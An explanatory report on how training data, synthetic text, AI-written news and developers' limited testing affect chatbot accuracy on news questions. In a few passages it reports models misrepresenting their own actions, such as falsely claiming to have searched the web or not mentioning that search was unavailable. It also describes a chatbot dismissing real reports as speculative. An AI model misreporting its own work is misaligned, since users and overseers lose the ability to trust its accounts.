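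Adding both newspapers and books to the training data tended to improve the models, while fiction seemed to make them worse. But the nine skills tested did not include answering questions about current news. The closest were world knowledge, which included quiz questions from the broadcaster NRK, and truthfulness, which covered common misconceptions.

The improvement may not be due to journalism itself. The extended mix was twice as large, so models were trained on each text about twice instead of three times, and more varied text may help whatever its source. The basic mix also already contained some newspapers. Much of the added text came from the National Library, which has digitised about 85% of the newspapers ever published in Norway. Such an archive could teach a model a great deal about the country, but it adds many more old facts than recent ones.

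The basic mix is roughly what developers would have if all of Norway's publishers opted out of training. On this evidence, the models would lose some general ability. How much they would lose on news is harder to estimate, partly because real opt-outs often come after developers have collected years of articles. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent releases over copyright concerns and stopped collecting new ones. But datasets made from earlier releases remain in use. The RedPajama models learned partly from C4, a dataset based on a single release from April 2019. An opt-out can therefore remove a newspaper's latest reporting but leave its older articles in the mix, which would make a model's memory more outdated. A larger share of the recent text may then come from sites whose operators want crawlers to copy them, such as those of the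 Pravda network.

For questions about recent events, a publisher's absence from search results probably matters more than its absence from training data, because training data can't contain a story published after the cut-off. For Gemini, one Google setting controls both.

### Memory when search is on

None of these experiments varies the mix of training data and then tests the model on news questions with search turned on. The link between generic training data and the errors in the EBU and Stanford tests is therefore an inference. A direct test would compare two models whose training data differs only in its share of recent news, using the same search tool and the same questions on the same day.

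The inference is plausible because a model's memory can affect its answers even when it can search. The model may not search if it can produce an answer from memory, as probably happened with ChatGPT and Maduro. If it does search, its query may contain outdated assumptions, such as the wrong year. It may also treat the results as doubtful, as ChatGPT did when it presented the reports of Maduro's capture as speculative.

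In the Stanford test, models overrode the evidence they had found in only about 1% of all answers. But the date in each question and the request for sources would have made the models more likely to search and to rely on the results. Someone who types "Who is the Pope?" into a chatbot gives no date and doesn't ask for sources.

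## The effect of synthetic training data

Many developers now train on both web pages and synthetic data, which is text that a language model wrote or rewrote. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix that repeats rephrased web pages several times and leaves out large pools of medium-quality originals.

The effect of synthetic training data on factual accuracy depends largely on where the facts in the text come from. A model can write a textbook chapter from its own knowledge, which carries its gaps and mistakes into the text. It can also rewrite a real document, which supplies the facts. Developers can also unknowingly collect AI-written pages from the web, such as newspaper articles written by a chatbot.

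### Model collapse

When a model learns from text that another model wrote from its own knowledge, rare facts can disappear. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse when it continues over many generations of models, each learning from the output of earlier ones. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output is much less varied than the original data and hardly resembles it.

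Suppose 100 articles cover the invented earthquake from the first section, and only one names the official who announced Monday's death toll. A model learns from them perfectly and writes 100 new articles, each with a 1% chance of naming the official. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The next model learns only from the new articles, so the name can't return once it is lost, and even if it survives this generation, it can be lost in a later one.

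| Generations of AI-written articles | Chance that the name has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| No limit | 99% |

If the process runs long enough, either every article names the official or none does, and the chance that every article does is 1%. A fact that half of the articles mention has practically no chance of disappearing in one generation.

The models in this example only forget. Real models also learn imperfectly, and their successors are trained on the mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next model was trained on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity on real text (lower is better) started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. Later models also produced some text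 that the original model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new text on the web is added to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When the stories written by each generation of models replaced the previous training data, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new batch, the models stayed as good or improved. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but fully synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

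Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove the result for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and round *i* adds an error proportional to 1/*i*². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

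In the earthquake example, keeping the original articles guarantees that at least one names the official. But after ten generations that could be one article in 1,100, and a model may not learn a fact that rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in image models trained on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the models still produced the main differences between faces but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites a finding that accumulating a lot of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

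Researchers disagree partly over what "collapse" means. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field has no general definition of it. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys the dispute, cites an argument that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. Developers are unlikely to discard all their human-written text, so total collapse is not the main worry for news answers.

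The loss of rare facts is a more realistic worry, and keeping old text protects against it less for news than for history. An archive from 2020 contains nothing about this week's earthquake, so the training data also needs original reports from this week.

### Phi-4 and the effect of size

Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, is a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives its training mix as 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% ordinary web pages, 20% code and 10% sources such as academic papers and books. Much of the synthetic text was based on real excerpts, not purely on a model's memory. But its main purpose was to teach reasoning through exercises and worked problems, not to pass on facts.

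| Model | Parameters | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 49.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 50.6 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped produce its training data, on science questions and competition mathematics, but it came last on SimpleQA. Much of its gap to the larger models there is probably due to size rather than the synthetic data, since all three models with 14 billion parameters scored below 8. Size isn't the only influence, since Llama scored twice as high as a Qwen model of about the same size.

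Phi-4 scored lower on SimpleQA than the other small models mostly because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. Before that training, it almost never declined to answer, and it scored higher than Qwen. As with the OpenAI models in the previous section, declining more often lowered its score but led to far fewer false answers.

Experiments that Microsoft ran before settling on the training mix are better evidence about the effect of the data. A model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on synthetic text, scored 12.1 points higher than Phi-3 on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA score was 7.7 points lower than Phi-3's. These models also differed from Phi-3 in ways other than their training data.

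In a more controlled comparison, Microsoft kept the model size and a quarter of the training text the same and varied the other three quarters. The table shows the results relative to the mix Microsoft finally chose.

| The other three-quarters of the training text | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web pages | −3.7 | +1.2 |
| Synthetic and ordinary web pages | +6.9 | −0.7 |

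Models trained on both web pages and synthetic text scored almost ten points higher on trivia than models trained only on synthetic text. Model size can't explain the difference. The final Phi-4 training mix included enough web text to avoid most of this loss, and after the main stage of training, Phi-4 scored only about one point below Phi-3 on TriviaQA.

Abdin and colleagues list factual errors among Phi-4's weaknesses and attribute them to the model's size. For example, it sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but unfamiliar name. Their experiments show that the choice of training text also affects these errors.

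### Rewriting real documents

Synthetic text can also improve a model's memory for facts. A model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it, but repeating the same page brings smaller and smaller gains. Rewriting the page repeats the facts in new words. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test of this method by the Chinese lab Moonshot on an early version of one of its models.

| Training text | Times the model read it | SimpleQA accuracy |
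|---|---|---|
| Original encyclopedia text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.9% |

The model saw each document's content ten times in all three cases, so the gain probably came from the wording. Moonshot had a language model rewrite the text in different styles and from different perspectives, then checked that each passage kept its source's meaning. Moonshot still lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems of using more synthetic data, and it rewrote the large collections in its final training data at most twice.

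*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 265 articles and short books. Models had not already learned many of the details in them, so the experiment is more like news than Moonshot's. The paper's program, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and concepts in a document and prompts GPT-4 to explain how two or three of them are related. It produced 455 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the original 1.3 million. After training on the generated text, Meta's Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39.5%. Training on the original documents lowered its score, and training on repeated paraphrases of them soon stopped adding much to it.

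Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges the knowledge already in its source text without adding any. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the program can state the link between A and C. With news, this could easily produce errors. Suppose one passage says that an official heads the disaster agency and another says that the agency counted 480 dead. A sentence saying that the official announced the 480 deaths sounds natural but may be false. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that EntiGraph can add claims absent from the source, and that the trained model then learns the errors of the model that wrote the synthetic text.

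The extra training raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points without search, but only about two when the model could search the 265 documents. With the search tool, the original Llama model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly and the EntiGraph version answered 62.6%. However, the tool found the right document for 99.6% of questions, which is much better than chatbots do with the day's news.

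Rewriting can also leave facts out. *AFCS* (2026) compares two established rewriting methods with a new one that works from a document's individual facts. After further training on 20 billion tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 3.6% to 4.0% on SimpleQA with either established method and to 5.6% with the new one. That is close to the 5.9% scored by a model with 32 billion parameters and no further training, though all these scores are low and some of the gain may come from the extra training.

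A rewriting model leaves out different things depending on its instructions. In *From Data to Device* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite German web pages as textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on better original pages. The rewritten text was 13% shorter, and the researchers think it mostly lost repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content. A news report rewritten this way could also lose its date, or the "at least" before a death toll.

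### How much synthetic text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rewritten web pages with textbooks that a model wrote from keywords and outlines. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on text that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic.

Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on web pages. Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web pages needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to predict text as accurately as web-only models, at least when there was a lot of training text. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. A mix with 33% textbooks eventually beat ordinary web text, but one with 67% did not. The researchers saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but the textbook mixes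 did show patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested mixes with 10% to 90% synthetic data and got the best scores at 60–80%, compared with about 30% for Kang and colleagues. The two studies used different rewriting instructions and different measures of success, so there is no reason to expect one ideal share. Both found that mixing in original web text helps.

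Neither result shows what share of synthetic data is best for factual accuracy. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the Phi-4 experiments show that a mix can improve a model's mathematics while making it worse at trivia. A developer who chooses the mix with the best average score could therefore reduce a model's factual recall without noticing.

### AI-written newspaper articles

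Developers choose how much synthetic text to generate, but they have less control over how much is already on the web. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

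The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was highest for weather (28%) and low for war (4%) and crime (5%). Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, it was 31%. Readers usually had no way to know, because only seven of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

False alarms probably explain very little of the 9.1%. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, almost none of which could have been written with ChatGPT. In a test sample, a second detector, GPTZero, gave a different result for about a fifth of the articles Pangram had flagged. If Pangram was wrong in all of those cases, the overall share would still be about 7%. Staff of Pangram's maker took part in the study, so it is useful that another company's detector mostly gave the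 same results.

Russell and colleagues then reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but AI may not be its only cause, because newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors to check what they publish.

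The 41% does not apply to the mixed articles, which the researchers did not review for errors. In 1,000 articles from the collection, about 52 would be AI-generated, and 21 of those would contain a hallucinated claim. About 909 would be human-written, and 45 of those would contain an error. Human-written articles may therefore still be the larger source of errors overall, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on five errors in a sample of 100.

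### From an article to an answer

Suppose a local newspaper uses a chatbot to turn a disaster agency's notice into a story, and "at least 1,150 dead" becomes "1,510 dead". Another chatbot could repeat the wrong number the same evening if its search finds the story, and its citation would lead to a real newspaper page containing that number. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a related effect, in which a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

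An error in a news story takes longer to reach a chatbot through training. A crawler copies the page into an archive, and other newspapers in the same group may republish the story. A developer's filters may accept the page because it is well written and comes from a newspaper. If the developer then has a model rewrite it, the error can turn up in several versions. A check like Moonshot's wouldn't catch this, because it compares the rewritten text with the source, and the source is wrong. Abdin and colleagues found that even minor errors in source documents could seriously damage the synthetic text made from them.

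A model would probably not learn a wrong death toll if thousands of other reports gave the correct one, but there might be no correct report to offset a false quotation from a town council meeting. Small newspapers use AI more than large ones, so errors may be most likely in stories that nobody else covers. The Pravda network deliberately exploits such gaps in coverage, known as data voids. The harm here would be similar, though nobody would intend to mislead.

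AI can also make old news look new. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who appeared to have republished old stories in updated, AI-assisted versions. If such a version is dated 2025 but keeps facts from 2021, a search tool that favours recent pages may rank it above a better source.

Developers can use detectors to give AI-written pages less weight in training. But detectors estimate whether AI wrote a page, not whether the page is true. Removing every page labelled AI-generated would have discarded the 59 articles in which Russell and colleagues found no hallucination and kept the five human-written ones with errors. It would also miss AI text within human-written articles. Pangram labelled one article human-written that contained an AI-looking quotation, which someone had probably supplied to the reporter.

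### Evidence of harm to news answers

Researchers have studied several of the steps by which synthetic text could lead to a wrong answer. Microsoft researchers found that models recalled facts less well when synthetic text replaced web pages, while Moonshot researchers found that recall improved when rewritten documents replaced repeated originals. Both groups tested general knowledge, not news. Russell and colleagues measured errors in published articles but did not examine whether those errors reached any model or chatbot.

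The claim that synthetic data makes chatbots' news answers less accurate is therefore an inference. For answers from memory, it is reasonable if a developer replaces much of the original reporting in its training data with text that a model wrote from its own knowledge. The inference is weaker for rewritten documents, which could make answers more accurate if the rewriting keeps names, dates and qualifiers. For answers that rely on search, an AI-written page in the results is a more direct danger than synthetic training data, because the chatbot can repeat the page's errors immediately.

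That danger would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could run an AI-text detector on the pages that chatbots cited in a test such as Stanford's and see whether wrong answers relied on AI-written pages more often than correct answers did. They would need to compare stories of the same kind, since local news is both harder for chatbots and more likely to come from a newspaper that uses AI.

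## What developers and publishers disclose

AI companies could test their chatbots on news more easily than outside researchers can, because they have the models, the search logs and millions of real questions. They publish results on factual accuracy with most new models, often in a system card (or model card), which describes a model's tests and risks. But they rarely give separate results for news. The only apparent exception is OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, contain no error rate for news questions in any language or country.

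| Model | Factuality test | Web search | Separate results for news or languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Conversations in which users had reported an error | Not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find | On | None |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | On | Apparently for news |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS: four kinds of factual task | On in one of the four | None |
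| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified: obscure facts | Off | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic: facts across languages | Off | One score for all languages |

### Errors that users reported

The main factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. The same test is the only entry under hallucinations in the tables of contents of two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

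OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. On a test made up only of the first model's mistakes, the first would score zero and the second about 90%, although they are equally accurate. The effect is probably smaller in OpenAI's test, because a model may correctly answer a question it got wrong before, and some of the conversations may come from models older than Sol.

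The test also contains only errors that users noticed. Users can tell something is wrong when code fails to run, but they usually don't notice when an earthquake's death toll is a day out of date. The test therefore probably underrepresents errors about the news.

### The 4.2% hallucination rate

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to trace changes to both figures after OpenAI first published the post on 3 September. By late afternoon Astra's rate had dropped to 2% and Sol's to 9.4%, and by the next evening both were back at their original values.

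OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. A two-point difference matters little for a score of 60%, but it is about half of a score of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the change was noise.

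The benchmark may measure whether a model misrepresents its own abilities, rather than whether it makes errors about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model evades restrictions. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. Sol's 12.2% on the benchmark is 2.9 times Astra's 4.2%, so the benchmark and this evaluation are probably the same test. If so, falsely claiming to have searched the web would count as a failure, but giving the wrong death toll would not.

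Another test in the system card is more clearly relevant to news. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final message didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. An improvement like this should help with questions such as *Wired*'s about Maduro's capture. It would help less when search works but returns the wrong pages. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it normally adds in its own products to discourage such failures, so the ChatGPT app may do better.

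### Tests on ordinary questions

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the GPT-5.2 models in December 2025. According to Aigazine, a website about AI, the company tested them on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI judge with web access check the answers.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
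| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes a roughly 30–40% drop in hallucinations. The share of answers with a major error did fall by about a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. It was only about a fifth lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had made major errors more often than GPT-5.

OpenAI also appears to have sorted some of the prompts by subject, including current events and news, and to have found fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each subject when the model could search. That would be close to the NewsBench result for a later model, GPT-5.5, whose claims the judge rejected 0.85% of the time. But NewsBench's judge runs on OpenAI models, so the two results are not fully independent. A single figure for news also can't show a gap like the one the Stanford test found between Hindi and English.

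xAI reported a similar test for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. On a sample of information-seeking questions from its users, with search on, it put the hallucination rate at about 4%, down from about 12% for an earlier model.

Sampling real questions makes a test more representative, but an average over all kinds of questions may hide a weakness on one kind. If news questions made up 5% of the sample and a model got 20% of them wrong, those errors would add only one percentage point to its overall error rate.

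OpenAI has sometimes published only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. The company also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. It gave no separate figure for news in either case.

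OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a section on factuality, but its post for the newer models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, does not.

### SimpleQA, BrowseComp and FACTS

OpenAI designed each SimpleQA question to have one short answer that doesn't change over time. This makes grading easy but excludes most of what makes news difficult. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly from memory on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could improve that much by learning more about the 20th century, without getting better at news questions. Perplexity advertised a SimpleQA score of 93.9% for its Deep Research mode, which uses search.

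BrowseComp tests search with questions written from known facts, each designed to make the fact hard to find but easy to confirm. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers to news questions are often easy to find but hard to confirm. Pages about an earthquake, for example, give different death tolls, and the chatbot has to work out which one is current. Persistent searching, which BrowseComp rewards, doesn't settle that.

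FACTS, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is broader. According to VentureBeat, it separates "contextual factuality" (staying faithful to material the model has been given) from "world knowledge factuality" (answering correctly from memory or the web). This resembles the distinction between verifiability and factuality. The overall score is the average of four parts.

| Part of FACTS | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro |
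|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer that stays faithful to a given document | 69.0% |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about images | 46.1% |
| Parametric | Answer factual questions from memory | 76.4% |
| Search | Answer with a search tool | 83.8% |
| Average | | 68.8% |

Every model scored below 70% overall. That average includes questions about images, which lowered Gemini's score considerably, and few people ask about the news that way, so it doesn't show how often chatbots get news questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.7 points higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lower on faithfulness to a document, at 69.0% compared with 74.2%. The older model may therefore have been the better choice for someone who wants an accurate summary of a news article.

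On the search part, which is the most relevant to news, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor. But the models all searched with Brave, an independent search engine, according to *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a lightly edited, AI-written summary from Hacks/Hackers. Using the same tool makes the comparison between models fair, but people use Gemini with Google's search and ChatGPT with OpenAI's. In *LiveNewsBench*, changing the search tool changed Claude's score by 42 points.

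Google built FACTS, and its own models ranked first and second. Like Forum AI, Google keeps some of the questions private, but it still chose what to measure.

Scores also come from tests under favourable settings. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. It also says that output in its tests may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools are different. The EBU's broadcasters used free versions with default settings, as most of the public does. Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's scores don't show how those models perform with Microsoft's search and instructions.

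### What Google and Anthropic add

The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists hallucinations as a general limitation and gives a knowledge cut-off of March 2026, though the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. The earlier date is useful because a user who saw only the later one might trust an answer from memory about events in the summer of 2025. Users still can't tell which domains have the earlier date.

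Anthropic has published results for two problems that matter for news, false premises and differences between languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model dealt honestly with false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Stanford test, an earlier Claude model flagged 78% of false premises in news questions. The two tests used different questions and grading, so their figures are not directly comparable.

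On ECLeKTic, which tests whether a model can use knowledge recorded in one language to answer in another, Mythos Preview answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time, leaving about 33% correct. The summary describes the model as well calibrated because it tended to say it was unsure rather than guess. Still, a chatbot that declined more than half of questions would not be very useful. Search could supply many of the missing answers, but ECLeKTic doesn't test that.

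For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6.

### Tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of how their models handle political questions. In October 2025, OpenAI described a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded to reflect different political positions. It used an AI model to check the answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, as many as 1% of political responses could show such signs.

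OpenAI left web search out of the test because search involves separate systems for choosing sources. For news questions, the choice of sources is one of the main ways bias can enter an answer.

Anthropic's November 2025 test, which concentrates on American politics, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides. A judge compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. Anthropic published the prompts and the grading instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test, which they can't do with NewsBench.

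Neither test measures accuracy. A chatbot that supported both sides of a tariff debate with the same outdated revenue figure could pass Anthropic's test. Forum AI's results suggest that a more accurate model is not necessarily more neutral, since GPT-5.5 ranked first of four models on factuality but third on neutrality.

### Publishers' own assistants

Some newspapers now run assistants that answer only from their own journalism. *The Washington Post* launched Ask The Post AI in November 2024, and the *Financial Times* has offered Ask FT since earlier that year. Restricting retrieval to one archive keeps out hoax sites and other outlets' conflicting figures. But the archive still contains outdated figures, such as death tolls that were revised the next day, and the model can still omit qualifiers such as "at least" when it repeats a figure.

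The best-known results for a publisher's AI product came from a leak. In December 2025 the news site Semafor reported on the *Post*'s personalised podcasts, in which AI voices discuss the paper's stories. In three rounds of internal testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed to meet the paper's standards. The *Post* released the podcasts anyway, and within days its staff reported invented and misattributed quotations.

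These percentages can't be compared directly with the 45% in the EBU review, because one fault can fail a whole script and a newspaper's standard for publication is probably stricter than the EBU's definition of a significant issue. The podcast results are still informative. The system worked from articles the *Post* had already edited, so poor search results can't explain an invented quotation. The model must have introduced it when writing the script.

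### Why news results are scarce

A news test goes out of date quickly. A developer that wants to show progress can run SimpleQA on this year's model and last year's, but to compare the two models on news, it would have to test both on the same day or save the search results.

Grading is also expensive. The EBU's review took 271 journalists, and developers release new models every few weeks. AI judges cost much less, but the one in NewsBench often disagreed with the experts.

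Publishing a bad result carries commercial risks too. Forlini notes that benchmark results help AI companies win customers. A high error rate for one newspaper's stories could help that newspaper in a dispute over licensing or copyright. These risks probably make companies more reluctant to publish, though the practical difficulties alone might explain the gap.

Developers have reasonable arguments. Better search and more willingness to admit uncertainty should improve answers on every subject, including news. Real conversations are private, and publishing the test questions would let other companies train on them. A score also depends on many settings, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, told Forlini that these settings often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

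A company could still publish an error rate for news, along with the number of questions, the date and the settings. Google has criticised Oumi's and NPR's questions as unlike what people search for. It could avoid that problem in its own test by using a random sample of the news questions it receives.

### The EBU's toolkit and request

The EBU and the BBC wrote their toolkit partly to show AI companies what to measure. Its four requirements for a good answer largely match the criteria the journalists used in their review. The toolkit also lists 38 ways answers fail, 14 of which concern sourcing.

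Many of these faults would be hard to catch with a test that asks for one name or number. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but seven was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy was banned in the Czech Republic, where no law permits or forbids it. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the stranded NASA astronauts were expected home in February, although they had already returned. Each answer starts from something true but gets the place, the legal position or the date wrong.

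Developers' tests cover parts of this list. The grounding part of FACTS checks whether an answer is faithful to a document, and the political bias tests check whether a model presents opinions as its own. The tests described above don't give separate results for whether quotations match their source or whether linked pages support the claims. Both are easier to automate than judging context, because a program can search the cited page for the quoted words.

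The EBU also asked developers to publish results regularly, by language and market. These would show gaps between languages and the effects of blocked crawlers and licensing deals, which differ from country to country. Uneven marking may have affected the EBU's own figures. A company could avoid this problem if it used the same judge everywhere and checked that judge against native speakers in each language.

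### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested their models and to give regulators the documentation on request. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". These can include harm to democratic processes, so regulators could ask how a model answers questions about elections. But the Act does not require developers to test models on news questions or to publish the full documentation.

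The Act requires companies to state accuracy levels for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Answering questions about the news doesn't by itself put a general-purpose chatbot in that class.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires owners of very large search engines, a category that has included Google Search and Bing since 2023, to assess every year whether their services endanger elections or public debate. They must also publish a report on the risks and their response. These requirements cover Google's AI Overviews because they are part of its search engine. The law largely lets companies choose what to measure, so Google can describe the risk of false answers without saying how often they occur.

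Data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so if a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can also demand a correction and complain to a regulator. This can fix a false statement about one person, but it doesn't require the company to find out how many similar statements its chatbot makes.

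## Why the studies' error rates differ

Most of the available error rates come from outside tests because developers publish so little about how their chatbots perform on news. The table restates the main results as failure rates, which range from 4.4% to more than 60%. Much of that spread would remain even if every study had tested the same chatbot.

| Study | Answers collected | Products tested | Questions | Unit graded | Grader | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
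|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | Four AI search engines | 1,450 general queries | Sentence | Paid graders | Citations don't fully support it | 48.5% |
| Tow Center | Published March 2025 | Eight AI tools | 1,600 requests to identify an article | Answer | Researchers | Wrong article, publisher or link | Over 60% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | 30 core questions | Answer | Journalists | A significant issue of any kind, including no direct link | 45% |
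| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Ten chatbots | Ten false claims, three prompts each | Answer | Analysts | Repeats the false claim | 35% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six models, from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-4o mini | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on same-day news | Chosen option | Computer program | Differs from the BBC's answer | 4.4–31.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | 55,393 trending searches | Claim | AI judge | Cited pages don't clearly support it | 11% |
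| Wilde and colleagues | By May 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 | 3,135 prompts on politics and current events | Answer | AI judge | At least one false claim | 8.9–42.9% |
| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots | 15 false narratives, two questions each | Answer | Journalists | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

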